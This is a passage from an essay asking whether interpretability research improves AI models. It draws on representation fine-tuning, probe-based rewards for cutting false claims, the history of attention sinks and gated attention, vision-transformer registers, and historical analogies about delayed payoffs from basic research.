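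For each concept, the version that Wu and colleagues introduced, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction w from 144 examples. It measures how strongly the activations h at each token point along w, averages the k highest values, and adds that multiple of w to the activations at every token:

h → h + (average of the k highest values of h·w) · w

ReFT-r1 uses the same direction to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. Its steering score was more than three times that of sparse autoencoders. LoReFT, an earlier version that can use several directions, beat LoRA when both learned from the same examples.

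Doing better on this task with the same data doesn't make a model more capable, because the task was only to make it bring up a subject, such as baseball, in its answers. Wu and colleagues also found that the model followed instructions less well as they increased the strength of any of the steering methods. Their benchmark doesn't test whether representation fine-tuning could teach a model to reason or write code better than ordinary fine-tuning does.

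Work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, comes closer to a capability gain. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's activations to train it to make fewer false claims. Checking every claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained cheap substitutes:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, marked which claims in the answers of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, were false.
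2. Prasad and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and predict which ones Gemini would mark as false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Further probes scored the result, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The scoring probes read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so Gemma couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations. Scoring a response this way cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with Gemini.

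Prasad and colleagues report that the finished system makes 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction comes from extra work while the model is answering. For each flagged claim, the system generates 32 possible responses and keeps the one with the best score. The 58 points divide as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
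| Seeing corrections earlier in the answer makes later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections fix or withdraw false claims | 13 |

With the same monitoring and corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent, so roughly half of the benefit required no training on the probes' scores. Only the 10 points from the trained model require no extra computation at run time.

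Those 10 points could count as a modest capability gain, since a model that makes fewer false claims is more useful. But performance on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, and withdrawing a false claim doesn't supply the true one. Prasad and colleagues did more to change how Gemma uses the information it already has than to add to its abilities. They also needed to know only that a probe could read Gemma's confidence in a claim, not how Gemma computes it.

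These results rule out a strict threshold of understanding for adjusting a model's behaviour. For general capability, the best evidence against a threshold is still the short convolution. The record better fits the looser idea that a little understanding brings small gains and more would bring larger ones. But that idea is hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of how much researchers understand, and some sound knowledge may not have reached working models yet.

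The fairest test would be a task for which people completely understand a network's algorithm. Simple arithmetic comes closest, and understanding the networks' algorithm for it did lead to a large gain in small networks. But engineers already knew how to program arithmetic, and the number format of ordinary computers worked even better. The AlphaGo argument is about abilities that nobody knows how to program, and researchers haven't yet understood a network well enough to write the program for such an ability by hand.

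## Are the gains only late?

Some sound knowledge about networks may not have reached working models yet. Short convolutions reached the largest open models about four years after the first papers on induction heads. If that delay is typical, most circuit research is too recent to have improved models.

### Where the time goes

A finding can be delayed at several points before it improves a network. It takes a long time to lead to a proposed design change when nobody knows what an observed pattern does for the network, or when the people who noticed it don't design networks. A convincing test of the proposal can then be delayed, mainly because of the price of compute, since a benefit may not show up in a model small enough for a university to train.

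The adoption delay is the time between testing a change and using it in large models. Developers usually have to make architecture changes before training starts, so even a proven change has to wait for the next big training run. Someone may also have to rewrite the software that makes the network run fast.

Cheaper compute would shorten the testing delay, but it wouldn't help when a finding gives researchers no change to test. AI agents that run experiments might shorten both the design and testing delays.

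### Why attention heads need somewhere to rest

The history of attention sinks is well enough documented to measure these delays. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that gets a large share of attention although it holds nothing useful. The cause is softmax, the function that converts a head's scores into shares. If the scores for n tokens are x₁ to xₙ, token i gets

share(i) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

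A head's attention shares are all positive and sum to one, so it has to attend to something. Suppose an induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token among 1,000 tokens and finds none. If every token scores 0, each gets 0.1 per cent, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the first token gets about 96 per cent. As long as that token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, as it should when there is no match.

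Xiao, Tian and colleagues gave this explanation and introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They argued that the first token becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is indeed unusually small.

### From a curiosity to a learned sink

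In 2019, long before the pattern had a name, researchers noticed that heads in BERT, an early Google language model, concentrated their attention on a token that only marks the end of a passage. The first proposals to change the architecture came in 2023, and an engineering problem prompted one of them. Storing a model's numbers at low precision makes it cheaper to run, but a few enormous activations make this difficult. In June 2023, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort connected these outliers to heads that had learned to contribute almost nothing, and proposed a gate that can switch a head off. The same year, Evan Miller suggested adding 1 to the denominator of softmax. With that change, if 1,000 tokens all score −10, their shares of attention add up to about 4 per cent instead of 100.

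Xiao and colleagues found a use for sinks that needed no new architecture. A model that processes an endless stream of text has to discard the stored keys and values of old tokens to save memory. When the researchers kept those of only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book rose to 5,158. When they kept those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

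The method ran up to 22 times faster than the workable alternative, recomputing the recent keys and values for each new token, although the model still loses access to whatever it discards. The gain came with almost no delay, because the same paper reported the finding and applied it to existing models.

Changes to the architecture looked much less promising. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million weights each: an ordinary one, one with Miller's softmax, and one with a learned token at the start of every text as a sink. The learned token made streaming simpler, since it was the only early token the model had to keep. But when each model kept four early tokens, their perplexities were nearly the same, at 18.05, 18.01 and 18.02 respectively.

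*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then explained more of what the enormous values do. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations examined at a layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. Setting the massive activations to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their averages made no difference, so they act as constants. They attract attention to certain tokens, whose value vectors then add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

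Sun and colleagues gave each head its own learned key and value for this purpose. This removed the massive activations from a small GPT-2 model, but the model performed no better than the ordinary one. They said they lacked the compute to try larger models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also tried several kinds of learned bias in small models and found comparable performance. By the end of 2024, a reasonable engineer could have concluded that the sinks that form during training were harmless and an adequate substitute for a learned bias.

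In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described two open-weight models in which each head has a learned number b in the denominator:

share(i) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^b + e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Miller's version is the special case b = 0. OpenAI compared its design to Miller's and to attention sinks, but it didn't say in its description of the architecture how much the change helped.

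The Chinese company Xiaomi published a test five months later. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion weights that copies OpenAI's sink term. In most of its layers, heads see only the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the storage and computation for attention on long texts almost sixfold. Before building it, Xiaomi compared designs with 32 billion weights on general knowledge (MMLU), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and school maths problems (GSM8K):

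| Design | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, no sink term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, with sink term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The sink term more than made up for the performance lost to the short windows on the first two tests, but it did not improve the result on the third. This is a capability gain because the model does at least as well with less computation.

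The short windows probably explain why earlier tests found nothing. A head that can attend to the whole text can always put its spare attention on the first token, so it doesn't need a learned sink. Once the first token drops out of a 128-token window, that attention has to go somewhere else. OpenAI's models also use 128-token windows in half their layers, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that heads in those layers have less access to the first token. So the learned sink may have become useful only after models adopted short windows, and more compute alone wouldn't have removed that delay.

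### Gated attention came from a sweep

The Qwen team at Alibaba reached a different remedy by trying variants. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token's vector x:

gated output = output ⊗ σ(x·W), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the gate, a head that finds nothing relevant can set its output close to zero. But Qiu and colleagues started from an earlier design, not from attention sinks. In that design, gates chose between several versions of a head, and much of the benefit remained when there was only one version to choose. They concluded that the gate itself was helping, and compared over 30 variants to find the best place and form for it. They present the connection to sinks as a hypothesis they tested while working out why the best gate outperformed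 the others.

These are some of the results for a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, after attention | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads, after attention | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| On the values, before attention | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Same for every input, after attention | 5.917 | 36.4% |

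The best gate also raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8 and slowed the model by less than 2 per cent. Extra experts that added twice as many weights as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The gate helped less in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13.

Removing the sink can't account for most of the lower perplexity, because the shared gate achieved 85 per cent of the improvement while still leaving 30 per cent of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the gate adding a nonlinearity between two matrix multiplications, which would otherwise be equivalent to a single, more limited one.

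Sinks may matter more when developers extend a model to longer texts than it trained on. Qiu and colleagues extended a gated model and an ordinary one from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding. Before the extension, the two models scored almost equally at 32,000 tokens on a test of finding and using information in long texts. Afterwards, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relied on sinks to regulate its attention and that the adjusted encoding disrupted those sinks, but they don't have a rigorous explanation.

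The gate has since spread to much larger models. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses it in the quarter of its layers that have full attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and accepts a million tokens, has the gate in 24 of its 93 layers. Rizwan and colleagues also trained models with about a million weights, but the gate failed to remove the sink in them, so someone who had tested the idea only at that size would probably have dropped it.

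The dates give these rough delays, counting from the 2019 observations of BERT:

| Delay | Learned sink term | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Design: finding to proposal | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| Testing: proposal to convincing public test | Over 2 years | Almost 2 years |
| Adoption: public test to use in a large model | None, as OpenAI had already adopted it | At most 16 months |

The estimated testing delay is probably too long, because companies test changes privately. OpenAI, for example, must have chosen its design before it trained the models it released in August 2025.

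### The circuit came last

None of these changes required tracing a circuit. The sink term and the 2023 gate came from a regularity observed inside the networks, combined with an argument about softmax that needs only the formula, and the 2025 gate came from a sweep.

Researchers traced a circuit for sinks only after the remedies were in use. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that it works as follows:

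1. The first layer's perceptron turns the label for position 1 into a vector with a few enormous entries.
2. Each head's key weights convert those entries into a key that points in a particular direction.
3. Each head adds the same learned vector to every query, and this vector points in roughly that direction too, so every query matches position 1.

In the layers studied, 56 per cent of attention went to the first token. Giving position 1 the label for position 2 cut that share to under 2 per cent, and removing the learned vector from the queries cut the share to 25 per cent. Blanking out the first token's own meaning changed nothing.

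This is careful circuit research, but it would have been a poor basis for a general remedy. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many other models lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks, so those models must produce them in a different way. The researchers warn that some remedies may therefore work for only one architecture. The gate works in several architectures because it removes the need for a sink, whatever circuit produces it. To design the gate, people had to know what sinks were for, which turned out to be easier to learn than how a network makes them.

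Explanations of the gate are also recent. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that a gate removes sinks only if it responds to the network's current representation of the text, and inferred that ordinary models use sinks as a kind of gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question how the gate suppresses sinks selectively instead of shrinking everything a head produces. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described the origin of massive activations as poorly understood, then traced it to a single entry in one layer's input.

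### Register tokens arrived quickly

A similar regularity in vision transformers led to an improvement with almost no delay. In September 2023, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported that large vision transformers produced much longer vectors for a few patches of an image, mostly dull background, than for the rest. They suspected that the network was storing information about the whole image in these patches, so they added a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The patches no longer had unusually long vectors, the attention maps became smoother, and DINOv2, one of the leading vision models, did better on later tasks.

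Oquab had also helped build DINOv2. Someone who notices a problem and can retrain the model doesn't have to wait for anybody else to take an interest. Meta kept the registers in DINOv3, a much larger successor released in 2025.

But the original explanation may have been wrong. Sun and colleagues replaced each register's contents with their average over 10,000 images, so the registers held no information specific to the image being processed. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four models. The registers seem to store constants, much like the first token in a language model.

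In 2025, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons. Redirecting those neurons' activity into an extra, untrained token while the model was running gave much the same benefits as trained registers. This finding is closer to circuit-level understanding, and the method removed the adoption delay because owners of existing models no longer had to retrain them. But it mainly made an existing improvement easier to obtain.

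### Number theory and the steam engine

People who expect the benefits of interpretability to come later often appeal to history. Potts, for example, points to fields that people once dismissed as obscure. Theoretical physics led to the atomic bomb, number theory to modern encryption and information theory to digital communication, and neural networks were out of favour until recently.

Number theory is the best of these examples. Fermat stated a theorem about remainders in 1640, and Euler published a more general version in 1763. In 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used it to design RSA encryption. To send the number 4 with a toy version of RSA, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again, and gets a remainder of 4. Euler's theorem guarantees that this works for every message. The design followed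 from the theory, and trying formulas at random would have been very unlikely to produce it.

But a long delay is a bigger problem for circuit research than for mathematics, because knowledge of a circuit can go out of date. Euler's theorem was as true in 1977 as in 1763, but the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced depends on a learned query vector that many newer models don't have.

The other examples on Potts's list are weaker. Claude Shannon developed information theory at a telephone company's research laboratory, so it was close to practical applications from the start. Neural networks were a technology that lacked enough data and compute, rather than a theory that lacked an application. The list also contains only successes. Plenty of obscure research stayed obscure, and without knowing how much, we can't tell how likely a neglected field is to become useful.

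Another common comparison is with the steam engine, which engineers built and improved for more than a century before they had a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s. In 1824 Sadi Carnot published his theory of the greatest efficiency any heat engine can reach, and others worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Sceptics of interpretability see AI the same way, and the gate fits their account well.

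The theory did eventually improve engines. Carnot's limit depends only on the temperatures (measured from absolute zero) between which the engine works:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

Carnot's theory sets a limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work. With surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 21 per cent for steam at 100°C and 49 per cent at 300°C. This showed engineers that they should aim for higher temperatures, and Rudolf Diesel started from the theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s. So the comparison supports both sides. However, Carnot's theory covered every heat engine, while a circuit in a neural network is more like a detailed account of one engine's valves.

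### A defence that promises nothing

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defended basic research at a workshop in December 2025. He was responding to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which accepts curiosity-driven projects but recommends that researchers check them against a measurable task. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of Venetian glassmakers, who were selling spectacles in 1600. Within a decade, Galileo had ground their glass into lenses for a telescope that magnified twentyfold. Venice's senators doubled his salary because he could show them distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, though doing so had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter.

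Bau says in his talk that AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and that they should ask what thinking is "even if there is no practical reason". Orgad and colleagues read him as arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, which is a reasonable argument but not the one he makes. If he is right, circuit research is worth doing whether or not it ever improves a model. His defence therefore can't explain why it has improved so few models.

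The Galileo story is ambiguous about the order of events. Craftsmen made the lenses and the first telescopes before anyone did astronomy with them. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons had a practical use about sixty years later, when surveyors timed the moons' eclipses to work out longitude. A reader of Bau's post objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he was trying to settle whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text.

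### How to test an appeal to delay

People can excuse any lack of results by saying that the gains will come later, whether or not the field will eventually succeed.

A stated delay can be tested. Suppose that n findings are all useful, and that each is equally likely to reach large models in any given year, after an average delay of τ years. The chance that none has arrived after t years is

e^(−n·t/τ)

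If ten findings take an average of 5 years to produce results, the chance that none has done so after 4 years is about 0.03 per cent, so a lack of results would nearly refute the claim. If the average delay is 50 years, that chance rises to 45 per cent, and a lack of results would be only weak evidence against the claim. Defenders who don't specify a delay can therefore always explain a lack of results by assuming a longer one.

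Neither Potts nor Bau predicts gains by a certain date, though Potts was writing for a meeting about interpretability's next five years and urged the field to "book some more concrete wins". A useful forecast might be that by the end of 2029, at least three of the ten largest open-weight models will contain a change that their developers trace to a published circuit, with a controlled test showing that the change saves compute.

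A rise in the share of interpretability findings that are adopted would also support the delay explanation. The share matters because the field has grown quickly, so the number of adopted findings could rise even if each one had the same small chance of adoption as before.

Shorter delays for newer findings would also be good evidence, but they are easy to measure wrongly. Any finding from 2024 that was used in large models by the end of 2026 took less than three years to get there. Findings that will take longer aren't counted yet, so recent delays always look short. The fair comparison is the share of each year's findings that are used in large models within, say, three years. Nobody has collected these figures, although Orgad and colleagues want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

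The few cases with known dates suggest that a useful finding about a network's internals can reach large models within two or three years of a concrete proposal. The clock-hand encoding of numbers could test whether this also holds for a circuit. Researchers published the mechanism in 2024 and a design based on it only a year later, but the encoding still needs a test in a large language model. If it passes and developers choose it over the ordinary computer format that beat it in small models, the gain will have been only late.
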